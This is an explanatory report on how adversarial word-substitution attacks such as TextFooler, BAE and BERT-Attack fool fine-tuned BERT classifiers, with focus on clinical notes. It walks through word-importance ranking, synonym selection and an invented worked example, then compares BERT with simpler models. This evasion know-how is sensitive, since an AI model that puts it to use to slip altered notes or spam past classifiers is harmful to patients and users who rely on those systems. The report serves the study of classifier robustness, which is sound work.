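# Adversarial vulnerability of fine-tuned BERT classifiers in clinical and other high-stakes text

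## How does a BERT classifier read a clinical note, and what counts as fooling it?

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. It learns general patterns of English from a large body of unlabelled text, and its users then train it further on labelled examples of a particular task. The task is often classification, which means assigning each text to one of a fixed set of categories. A BERT model trained in both stages to do this is called a fine-tuned BERT classifier. In medicine, the text is often a clinical note, which staff write during care, such as a discharge summary, a radiology report or a pathology report. The categories might be diagnoses, or a forecast of whether the patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Far larger language models have appeared since 2018, but researchers still often use BERT in work on language processing.

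These classifiers can score well on ordinary text and still misclassify it when one word is swapped for a near-synonym. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which describes an open-source toolkit for such tests, gives an example from a BERT classifier of film reviews. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but rated it as negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect". *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) addresses the same problem in medical text, where a wrong answer can do more damage.

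### From a sentence to a prediction

In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) built a classifier that predicts readmission from discharge summaries. They illustrate it with a sentence typical of their notes, about a patient with "acute chronic diastolic heart failure in the setting of volume overload" caused by sepsis.

BERT first splits the sentence into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A common word such as "heart" has its own token, while rarer terms are split into several. *BioBERT* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "immunoglobulin", which becomes seven pieces (I, mm, uno, g, lo, bul, in). The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in the base version, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

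Next comes attention, the step that mixes information across the whole text. From each token's vector the model computes three more, a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "failure", it compares the query of "failure" with the key of every token in the text, including "diastolic", "volume" and "sepsis". The comparison gives each token a weight:

$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

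Here $q$ is the query, $K$ holds all the keys and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The new vector for "failure" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 of these attention mechanisms, for a total of 144. When Huang and colleagues plotted one of these mechanisms for the heart failure sentence, "acute" and "chronic" received high weight whichever token supplied the query. They liken this to a model that only counts words.

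To get from many token vectors to one answer, BERT places an extra token, which stands for no word, in front of every text. Attention updates it along with the rest, so its final vector can draw on the whole text and serves as a summary. The user adds an output layer that turns this summary vector, $h$, into a probability:

$$P(\text{readmission}) = \sigma(Wh)$$

$W$ is a set of learned weights, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $Wh$ comes to 0.2, the probability is 0.55; at −0.2 it is 0.45. With a cut-off at 0.5, that small shift changes the predicted category. (The formula shows a single layer. Huang and colleagues used three in their experiments.)

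The base version of BERT has 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which get their first useful values in pretraining. Devlin and colleagues pretrained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia articles. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage follows another.

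Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained values. The user feeds in notes with known outcomes, measures how far each predicted probability lies from the recorded label, and adjusts all the parameters, including the pretrained ones, to narrow the gap. For a task with two labels, a single output layer adds 1,536 new weights to the existing 110 million. Devlin and colleagues warn that the summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had 2,963 positive labels, for admissions followed by a readmission within 30 days, and 42,358 negative ones.

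BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. The cost of attention grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long takes about four times the work. Because medical terms break into pieces, 512 tokens also hold fewer than 512 words. A user can cut a long note off at the limit, in which case nothing after the cut affects the answer. Huang and colleagues instead joined each patient's notes, split them into stretches of the maximum length, scored each stretch separately and combined the scores:

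$$P = \frac{P_{\max} + P_{\text{mean}}\, n/c}{1 + n/c}$$

$P_{\max}$ and $P_{\text{mean}}$ are the highest and average scores over $n$ stretches, and they set $c$ to 2. The rule includes the highest score because the relevant passage may be in only one stretch. The average reduces the effect of a single outlier and gets more weight as the notes get longer. If one stretch scores 0.8 and the rest score 0, the patient's predicted risk is 0.6 with two stretches and 0.2 with ten. This rule beat a plain average by 3 to 8%. Attention still does not cross from one stretch to the next, so a mention of sepsis in the first cannot change how the model represents "heart failure" in the second. Likewise, an altered word affects the patient's score only through its own stretch.

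### The medical versions of BERT

Clinical notes are full of jargon and abbreviations, and their grammar differs from that of books and encyclopedias. Ordinary BERT correctly predicted 49.5% of hidden tokens in intensive care notes, compared with 85.7% after Huang and colleagues pretrained it on such notes. Several groups have therefore pretrained BERT on medical or scientific text, and Moradi and Samwald tested four of the resulting models.

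Lee and colleagues created BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on abstracts from PubMed, the index of biomedical research (4.5 billion words), and on full papers from its companion archive (13.5 billion words). They kept BERT's original vocabulary, so BioBERT still splits "immunoglobulin" into seven pieces.

In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) created Bio-ClinicalBERT by training BioBERT further on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of patient records. They also made a version using only discharge summaries. On a test of reasoning about pairs of medical sentences, the extra training raised accuracy from BioBERT's 80.8% to 82.7%, while ordinary BERT scored 77.6%. All the notes come from intensive care at one Boston hospital, which Alsentzer and colleagues consider a limitation because care practices differ between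 institutions. Huang and colleagues used the same database to build a separate model, also named ClinicalBERT.

Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained SciBERT from scratch on the full text of 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science. Its new vocabulary is about the same size as BERT's but shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's.

BioMed-RoBERTa is based on RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on far more text, over 160 gigabytes. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued that pretraining on 2.68 million biomedical papers. Of the four models, only Bio-ClinicalBERT was pretrained on clinical notes, while the medical text used to train the other three came from published research.

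### How simpler models read the same sentence

BERT is a transformer, a network built from attention layers. In this report, "simpler model" means any classifier without a pretrained transformer.

The simplest model counts words. Huang and colleagues built one that kept the 5,000 most frequent words in their notes and recorded how often each occurred in a given text. The heart failure sentence becomes a row of 5,000 numbers, nearly all zero, with a 1 for "acute", a 1 for "failure" and so on. Logistic regression multiplies each count by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the total through the same sigmoid function that BERT's output layer uses. Because the model ignores word order, the sentence would get the same score with its words reversed.

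A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, can also use word counts, or it can use word vectors. Methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words used in similar ways have similar vectors. "Discharge" has the same vector whether it refers to a patient leaving hospital or fluid leaking from a wound. A common approach is to average the vectors of all the words in the note and use the average as the forest's input. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the 17th number exceeds 0.3, and then votes for a category. The forest returns the category with the most votes or each category's share of the votes.

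Convolutional networks keep some word order. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) compares BERT with a convolutional network that slides windows of three, four and five words along the text, with 100 learned filters for each window size. A filter gives a high score where the words match a pattern it has learned, perhaps "diastolic heart failure". In the standard design, the network keeps each filter's highest score, wherever in the text it occurs, and uses those scores to classify the text.

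Recurrent networks process words in order, updating a running summary after each one. The most common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has learned gates that control how much of the old summary is kept at each new word. Jin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both started from fixed word vectors and ran their networks in both directions, so that the interpretation of a word like "failure" depends on the words before and after it. Some researchers also combine simpler models into a stacked ensemble, in which another model learns how to weigh their predictions.

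Simpler models come close to BERT at predicting readmission. Huang and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out the patients who return (1 is perfect). Their clinical BERT scored 0.701, the recurrent network 0.686, ordinary BERT 0.678 and the word-count model 0.674. The spread between repeated runs was 0.016 to 0.029, about as large as the gaps between models. Choosing a simpler model for its resistance to attack would sacrifice little accuracy on this task.

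### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model errs, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Jin and colleagues put it formally. For a classifier $F$ and a text $X$, the altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$ must satisfy

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

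An edit fools the classifier if it changes the predicted label while keeping a similarity score between the original and edited texts, which ranges from 0 to 1, at or above a threshold $\epsilon$. Jin and colleagues compute the score by turning both texts into vectors with a separate language model and measuring the angle between the vectors.

The formula is looser than the definition in words. It does not require the classifier's first answer to be right, so experimenters add that condition. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), for example, counts an attack as successful only if the classifier labelled the original text correctly. The formula also leaves out human judgement. Jin and colleagues want human readers to give the altered text the same label, to find its meaning the same and to find it fluent, and a similarity score is only a proxy for those judgements. If an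 attacker changed "chronic" to "acute", the score might stay high even though the medical facts had changed, and the classifier might well be right to change its answer. In readmission prediction, readers cannot check the label against the note, because the label records what later happened to the patient. The test for that task has to be whether the altered note still reports the same facts.

An adversarial example differs from a typing error in intent. A hurried doctor might write "diastloic" by accident, while an attacker may choose the same misspelling after trying many changes and finding that this one fools the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly excludes failures that don't involve adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

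NIST distinguishes poisoning attacks from evasion attacks. In poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies examples during training, and the model learns the wrong thing from them. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion, which happens after deployment and changes the incoming text without changing the model.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows some or all of the model's internals, such as its parameters, and can use them to calculate which words matter most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and look at the outputs. These usually include the model's confidence in each label, so the attacker can tell whether a change has brought the answer closer to flipping. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses the strictest setting, in which the attacker sees only the final label. Most of the attacks in the coming sections are black-box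 word-substitution attacks, which search for replacement words, meant to be synonyms, that change the classifier's answer.

### Measuring an attack

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 notes correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 720 of those 900. In a typical success, the attack replaces 10 words of a 200-word note.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 notes correct before the attack | 90% |
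| After-attack accuracy | 180 of 1,000 notes still correct | 18% |
| Attack success rate | 720 of the 900 correct notes turned into errors | 80% |
| Perturbation rate | 10 of 200 words replaced | 5% |

After-attack accuracy depends on the model's original accuracy. If a weaker classifier gets 600 notes right and the attack flips 420 of those predictions, its accuracy also ends at 18%, but the attack's success rate is only 70%. The success rate is therefore a better measure of how easily each model is fooled when comparing BERT with a less accurate model.

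Papers calculate the success rate differently. *TextDecepter* defines it as clean accuracy minus after-attack accuracy, which gives 72 points in the example. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides the number of adversarial examples by the number of sampled texts, which also gives 72%. *GenFighter* (2024) divides by the number of texts the attacker attempted, which gives 80% if the attacker skips texts the model already misclassified. An eight-point gap between two papers may therefore come only from their different formulas.

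The perturbation rate needs similar care because it can leave out failed attacks. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) averages it over only the adversarial examples the attack produced, which excludes texts on which the attack failed, however many words the attacker tried to change. The same paper counts queries, the number of times the attacker submits a text to the model. A high count makes an attack slower, and harder to carry out against a system that limits or logs its use.

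## How does an attack find the words that change the answer?

Most studies of attacks on medical classifiers use TextFooler or a close variant. Jin and colleagues first posted TextFooler in 2019, in the paper that gives the formal definition of an adversarial example above. TextFooler is a black-box word-substitution attack that relies on the classifier's confidence in each label.

Trying every possible rewording would take far too long. If each of six words in a sentence can be kept or replaced with one of 50 alternatives, the sentence has about 18 billion versions. TextFooler therefore finds the words the classifier relies on most and replaces them one at a time until the label changes.

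### Ranking the words

The attack deletes one word from the text, submits what remains, and notes how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. It then restores the word and deletes the next one. The size of the fall is the word's importance score:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_Y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label $Y$, $X$ is the full text and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. Sometimes deleting a single word is enough to flip the label to a wrong one, $\bar{Y}$. In that case the attack also adds the wrong label's gain:

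$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

The extra term moves such words towards the top of the ranking. With only two labels, it doubles the score, because one label gains whatever the other loses.

The attack then skips stop words, common function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar. The version of TextFooler in TextAttack, the toolkit behind the "spotless performance" example, includes "no", "not" and "without" in its stop-word list. This matters for clinical notes, which often record what a patient does not have. The attack cannot replace "no" in "no chest pain", but it can replace "denies" in "denies chest pain" because "denies" is not on the list.

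Deletion is one of several ways to rank words. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a comparison of search strategies, also covers replacing each word with a token that stands for unknown words, and weighting that result by the damage the best available replacement does. All of these methods rank the words once, at the start, so the number of texts the attacker must submit grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the attack retested every remaining word after each change, that number would grow with the square of the length.

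### Choosing the replacements

For the highest-ranked word, TextFooler looks up candidate replacements in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms. It compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them widens. It keeps up to 50 of the nearest words whose similarity to the original is above 0.7. A larger pool or a lower cut-off would give the attack more words to try, but the added words would be further from the original in meaning.

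Two filters shorten this list. A part-of-speech filter removes candidates of a different grammatical type from the original word, such as a verb in place of a noun. A sentence filter then puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder to compute the similarity score from the formal definition. It drops any candidate that scores below the threshold.

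The sentence filter improves the replacements but weakens the attack. In one film review, TextFooler changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot" with the filter on and to "melrose mise" with it off. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell to 11.5% with the filter and 6.2% without it.

The attack submits each surviving version to the classifier. If any change the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the version that most lowers the score for the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best available step each time and never revises an earlier one. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

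Two studies that report using TextFooler may have run somewhat different attacks. TextAttack's developers found that the code Jin and colleagues released uses a word-similarity cut-off of 0.5, although the paper gives 0.7, and they adopted 0.5. Their version also allows swaps between nouns and verbs. It compares each new text with the previous altered version, so small shifts in meaning can add up over several replacements. It applies the sentence filter to a 15-word window and skips it for shorter texts. The developers caution in TextAttack's documentation that success rates are hard to compare unless the constraints are equal, since a higher rate may only reflect looser constraints.

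### A worked example

The note, scores and candidate words in this example are invented. A classifier sorts notes into "heart failure" and "other". It correctly gives the note "Worsening shortness of breath and severe swelling in both legs" a 0.91 probability of heart failure.

| Deleted word | Probability of heart failure | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| swelling | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| breath | 0.62 | 0.29 |
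| worsening | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| legs | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| shortness | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| severe | 0.89 | 0.02 |

Deleting "swelling" flips the label, so its score includes the extra term: (0.91 − 0.44) + (0.56 − 0.09) = 0.94. The other scores are simple differences. The remaining four words, "of", "and", "in" and "both", are stop words.

The attack starts with "swelling". Its neighbours might include "swollen", "bulge", "inflammation", "puffiness" and "edema". "Swollen" is an adjective, so the part-of-speech filter removes it. "Bulge" changes the sentence too much to pass the sentence filter. The classifier then scores the sentence with each of the three remaining words, giving heart failure a probability of 0.93 with "edema", 0.74 with "inflammation" and 0.63 with "puffiness".

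None of these changes the label, so the attack keeps "puffiness" and moves on to "breath". Two replacements for "breath" change the label: "respiration" lowers the probability to 0.41 and "breathing" lowers it to 0.46. The attack uses "breathing", even though the drop is smaller, because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The classifier labels the resulting sentence, "Worsening shortness of breathing and severe puffiness in both legs", as "other".

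The attack has replaced two words out of ten, a perturbation rate of 20%. The English is slightly clumsy, but a doctor would recognise the same two symptoms. "Edema" is the word a doctor would be most likely to use for the swelling, and the attack rejected it because it made the classifier more confident. Among words that pass the filters, the search favours those the classifier handles worst. (In TextAttack's version, this ten-word sentence would skip the sentence filter, and "bulge" would stay on the list.)

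### How much the search matters

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking step by having the attack pick words at random instead. They replaced the same share of words as before and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on three tasks. In the sentence-pair task, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Words replaced | Clean accuracy | Random words | Ranked words |
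|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16.7 | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| News topics | 22.0 | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
| Sentence pairs | 18.5 | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |

On film reviews, the attack succeeded 87% of the time when it used the ranking to choose words and 21% when it chose them at random. The random version still searched for the most damaging synonym of each word it chose, so picking the synonyms at random too would probably be less effective.

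*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test on sentence pairs, with replacements taken from a masked language model. BERT's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack began with the most important words, to 20.2% when it took words in random order, and to 27.2% when it began with the least important. The gaps are smaller than in Jin and colleagues' test, but here the attack could make up for a poor order by changing more words. It replaced 8.8% of the words when it followed the ranking and 15.0% when it reversed the ranking. The ranking therefore helps most when the attacker can change only a few words, though the search for a damaging replacement accounts for much of the drop in accuracy in either case.

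Simpler models also withstand random changes far better than targeted ones. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) attacked logistic regression, a convolutional network and a recurrent network on two sets of film reviews. Altering a random 10% of the words succeeded 0.8% to 2.7% of the time. The full attack succeeded 80% to 95% of the time and usually altered fewer words.

Even random edits can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) misspelled words in eight sets of texts. On average, misspelling random words cut a recurrent network's accuracy by 7% of its original value, compared with 68% when they chose the words with their best ranking method. On spam emails, however, random misspellings cut it by 30%.

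Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, tested changes chosen without any search. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to detect spam text messages, then applied a fixed series of changes to a few spam messages: look-alike characters ("netw0rk cust0mer"), extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase. No message went from spam to non-spam, and after the character changes the classifier detected one message it had originally missed. The test provides little evidence about word-substitution attacks, since it covered only a handful of messages and replaced no words with synonyms. But it fits the wider pattern that changes chosen without consulting the classifier often fail.

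For a hospital, this means that a classifier could pass a test with random synonyms and still be easy to fool on purpose.

### Where the replacement words come from

TextFooler's word vectors give each word the same list of neighbours in every sentence, so the attack can choose a substitute that fits the wrong meaning of a word. Jin and colleagues report that it replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". The same could happen with a clinical word that has two meanings, such as "discharge", and the attack relies on its filters to reject the bad substitute.

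Word vectors can also place opposites close together, because opposites occur in similar sentences. While building TextBugger, Li and colleagues found that "better" could be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in some sets of vectors. The medical equivalent would be replacing "worsening" with "improving". TextFooler's vectors reduce this risk because they are tuned for synonyms, but they come from general English. If a drug name is missing from them, the attack cannot replace it because it has no neighbours.

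Masked language models take context into account. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the chosen word, has BERT predict replacements, and keeps up to 50 that pass a part-of-speech filter and a sentence filter. Its examples read more naturally than TextFooler's. From the film review "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

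A word that fits the gap can still have the wrong meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that in "the food was good", BERT may well replace "good" with "bad". They rely on the sentence filter to remove such words. BAE can also insert words beside those already in the text, which made it much stronger in their tests. On one set of film reviews, BERT kept 46% accuracy when BAE could only replace words and 16% when it could also insert them. Insertion is risky in medicine because adding "possible" before "pneumonia" changes what the note reports.

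Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible while the masked language model predicts replacements. In their example, "I like the cat", the model could just as easily predict "dog" if "cat" were hidden. Keeping "cat" visible shifts the predictions towards related meanings. BERT-Attack also gets candidates for every position in a single pass through the model. On restaurant and business reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%.

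Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of BERT-Attack's candidates are opposites of the original word or unrelated to it. They remove opposites with a synonym dictionary, but only in tasks that classify opinions. Even a perfect filter for opposites would miss other substitutes that change the meaning of a clinical note. In the invented sentence above, a masked language model could complete "severe ___ in both legs" with "pain", "weakness" or "cramps". All of these fit and none is the opposite of "swelling", but each describes a different symptom.

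Long medical terms are also hard to replace. BERT-Attack builds replacements for a split word by combining candidates for each of its pieces, then ranks the combinations by their plausibility under the masked language model. With only 10 candidates per piece, the seven pieces of "immunoglobulin" give 10 million combinations. The attack can skip split words, and on reviews this raised BERT's accuracy under attack only from 5.1% to 7.1%. Skipping them would probably weaken the attack more in medical text, where more of the important words are split.

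Many medical terms consist of several words, and an attack that replaces one word at a time can break them up. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) gives an example in which BAE changed "pulmonary eosinophilia", a lung condition, to "pulmonary disease", which loses the diagnosis. In the same sentence, BAE replaced the drug name "clozapine" with "hydrochloride", which is part of many drug names and doesn't identify any one drug.

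Mondal's own attack, BBAEG, uses medical thesauri to avoid such errors. A separate program marks the names of drugs and diseases and links them to entries in DrugBank, a drug database, and MeSH, a controlled vocabulary of medical terms. The attack replaces each name as a whole with a listed synonym and uses a masked language model to suggest replacements for other words. If that fails, it tries misspellings, and then writes out numbers as words. In the example, clozapine became "clozapinum" and pulmonary eosinophilia became "Loeffler Syndrome".

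These replacements are more faithful but still imperfect. "Clozapinum" is the drug's Latin name, which few doctors would write in an English note. Loeffler syndrome is one form of pulmonary eosinophilia, so the new sentence is more specific than the old one. BBAEG also replaced "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", a term that psychiatrists gave up in the early twentieth century. A classifier that has rarely or never seen the old name might fail on it, but real notes are unlikely to contain it.

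In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) replaced the names of chemicals and diseases with the closest term in UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. They did no search and did not use the model under test to choose words. In one sentence, "warfarin", a blood thinner, became "potassium warfarin", which specifies a salt that the original does not mention. A thesaurus like this groups terms for indexing and retrieval, and terms in the same group are not always interchangeable in a patient's record.

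### Changing letters and using gradients

Tiwari and Zhang (2024), in *Implications of Minimum Description Length for Adversarial Attack in Natural Language Processing*, group attacks on text by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. DeepWordBug, a character attack by Gao and colleagues, ranks the words by importance and then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in the top-ranked ones, so that "computer" might become "comptuer". A model with a fixed list of whole words treats the misspelling as an unknown word and loses its meaning. BERT instead splits it into smaller pieces, which may have little to do with the original word. For each important word, TextBugger tries four character edits and a whole-word replacement chosen using word vectors, and keeps whichever does the most damage. Readers can usually work out a misspelled word, so character edits carry less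 risk of changing the facts in a note, but the errors are visible and a spelling checker may correct them.

White-box attacks can replace much of this trial and error with calculation. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed for models that read text letter by letter, uses the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss, $J$, measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient shows how it would respond to small changes in the input. The estimated effect of changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ at a given position is

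$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the inputs that indicate whether each letter is present at that position. One run of the classifier and one backward pass to compute the gradient give this estimate for every possible letter change at once. A black-box attacker would have to submit each altered text separately. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to move the classifier's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%.

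The same calculation works for whole words, but Ebrahimi and colleagues had much less success with it. They attacked a convolutional network trained on film reviews and allowed at most two replacements per text. Each new word had to match the original's part of speech and have a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the network had classified correctly. TextFooler accepts less similar words and sets no limit on how many it replaces. The two tests used different models and data, but the contrast suggests that an attack's success rate depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the text.

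## Is BERT easier to mislead than simpler models?

Whether BERT is easier to mislead depends on the simpler model. In a 2025 test on medical text, TextFooler fooled a BERT classifier about three times as often as a random forest, but this test has the most serious flaws of the comparisons. BERT is usually harder to fool than convolutional and recurrent networks.

### A test on descriptions of lung disease

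Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana (2025), in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text*, trained classifiers on the text from a dataset of lung X-rays paired with written descriptions. The descriptions read as if patients had written them ("I feel very tired and anxious, and I have a fever"), so they are not clinical notes. They fall into eight categories, such as "normal", "lower density" and "obstructive pulmonary diseases", with 10,000 texts in each.

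Their BERT model was MedBERT, a version pretrained for medical text. For the simpler models, they represented the texts with three sets of word vectors (Word2Vec, GloVe and FastText). On each set they trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and two decision-tree methods, random forest and XGBoost. They kept the default settings throughout. The random forest was the most accurate overall, so they chose it as the one simpler model to attack. They also built a stacked ensemble from the three simpler models with the best average results.

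Before the attack, each of the three target models classified at least 99.97% of the test texts correctly. Maulana and colleagues then ran TextFooler on 1,000 texts per model. They repeated the attack using a masked language model instead of TextFooler's synonym vectors to propose replacement words.

| Source of replacement words | Model | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
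| Synonym vectors | MedBERT | 14.60% | 85.40% |
| Synonym vectors | Random forest | 72.30% | 27.63% |
| Synonym vectors | Stacked ensemble | 94.60% | 5.31% |
| Masked language model | MedBERT | 64.70% | 35.53% |
| Masked language model | Random forest | 82.20% | 17.72% |
| Masked language model | Stacked ensemble | 95.90% | 4.00% |

With 1,000 texts per model, sampling error would shift these success rates by about three points at most, so the differences between the models are real for this dataset. But their size depends heavily on the attack. The attack success rate is 58 points higher for MedBERT than for the random forest when the replacements come from synonym vectors, and 18 points higher when they come from the masked language model. Replacements from a masked language model can be effective, as BERT-Attack's results on business reviews showed. Maulana and colleagues attribute the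 drop to a weakness in their modified attack.

They also measured how similar the successful adversarial examples were to the original texts. With synonym vectors, similarity averaged 83% for the stacked ensemble, 75% for the random forest and 71% for MedBERT. They conclude that small edits are enough to fool the ensemble, while MedBERT takes larger ones. But the averages cover very different sets of texts, because the attack fooled MedBERT on 854 texts and the ensemble on only about 53, probably ones it had classified with low confidence. The ensemble's higher average therefore does not show that it is more fragile.

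### Problems with the lung test

The paper's abstract and results table give different figures. The abstract puts TextFooler's success rate at 76.8% for MedBERT, 28.73% for the simpler model and 5.21% for the ensemble. The table is more credible because its success rates mostly agree with the accuracies beside them. For example, if the random forest classified 999 of the 1,000 texts correctly before the attack and 723 after it, the attack succeeded on 276 of 999, or 27.63%, which matches the table. Only MedBERT's result with the masked language model fails this check. If 64.70% of the texts were still classified correctly, the attack can't have succeeded on more than 35.30%, but the table lists 35.53%. These errors are small, and both sets of figures rank the models in the same order.

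The near-perfect accuracy is a bigger concern. Maulana and colleagues call it unrealistic and suggest that it comes from overfitting or data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches the model during training. They write that they made sure their data split caused no leakage, but they leave the cause of the high scores to future research.

The texts seem to come from a smaller collection that somebody enlarged by copying each text many times, adding random words and dropping others. Rare words appear at random, as in "My popeyed skin and nails are bluish" or "an antagonistical problem", and other words are missing. The four misclassified texts that the paper prints all repeat "i can't breathe" several times, with words such as "gastrolobium" and "uvulotome" scattered among the repeats. Two of the four are labelled "chest changes" and two "encapsulated lesions".

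If that is what happened, a random split would put copies of the same text in both the training and the test data. A classifier could then score almost 100% by memorising the training texts. The attack would mainly measure how many words must change before a model misclassifies a text it has memorised. A random forest might withstand many such changes and still be easy to fool on a new patient's description.

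The word vectors raise another doubt. Naive Bayes was 57.72% accurate with GloVe, 79.89% with Word2Vec and 99.97% with FastText. Logistic regression was 82.88%, 91.21% and 99.98% accurate with the same vectors. With FastText, all five simpler models finished within 0.01 percentage points of one another, although they work in very different ways. FastText can represent unfamiliar words because it builds vectors partly from sequences of letters, and that may help with such odd text. But the FastText software can also learn vectors from labelled examples. If the vectors had been trained that way on the whole dataset, they would already encode the correct labels, and any classifier could recover them.

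Maulana and colleagues do not explain the jump, so this is only one possibility. It matters because the random forest they attacked was 99.98% accurate, which matches the FastText version. Part of its resistance could come from the vectors and disappear with different ones. They could have checked this easily by attacking the Word2Vec version, which was 99.97% accurate.

The comparison also includes only one BERT model, MedBERT, and ordinary BERT might have done better or worse on the same texts. The experiment shows a large difference between three classifiers on one unusual dataset. It needs to be repeated on cleaner text before anyone uses it to choose a hospital system.

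### BERT against convolutional and recurrent networks

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT on five datasets. BERT was the hardest to fool on all five. On single-sentence film reviews, its accuracy after the attack was 11.5%, compared with 2.8% for the convolutional network and 3.1% for the recurrent network. BERT also started from a higher accuracy, so the table gives attack success rates, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

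| Texts | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 96.4% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| Film reviews, full length | 100.0% | 99.7% | 85.0% |
| Restaurant and business reviews | 98.8% | 97.8% | 93.2% |
| News topics | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.7% |
| Real and fake news | 83.6% | 82.6% | 80.3% |

BERT was also harder to attack. The attack had to replace a larger share of the words on all five datasets, and on full-length film reviews it submitted an average of 1,134 texts to BERT for each review, compared with 524 for the convolutional network and 666 for the recurrent one. BERT's advantage is still modest in practice, because a model that is fooled 85% of the time is little safer than one that is fooled every time.

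The advantage nearly disappears when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On sentence pairs from image captions, TextFooler's success rate was 95.5% against BERT and 95.8% and 94.1% against two models built on recurrent networks. On a more varied set of pairs, the rates were 88.7% for BERT and 90.6% and 90.1% for the other two. These sentences average only 8 to 12 words, so each replacement changes a large part of the text.

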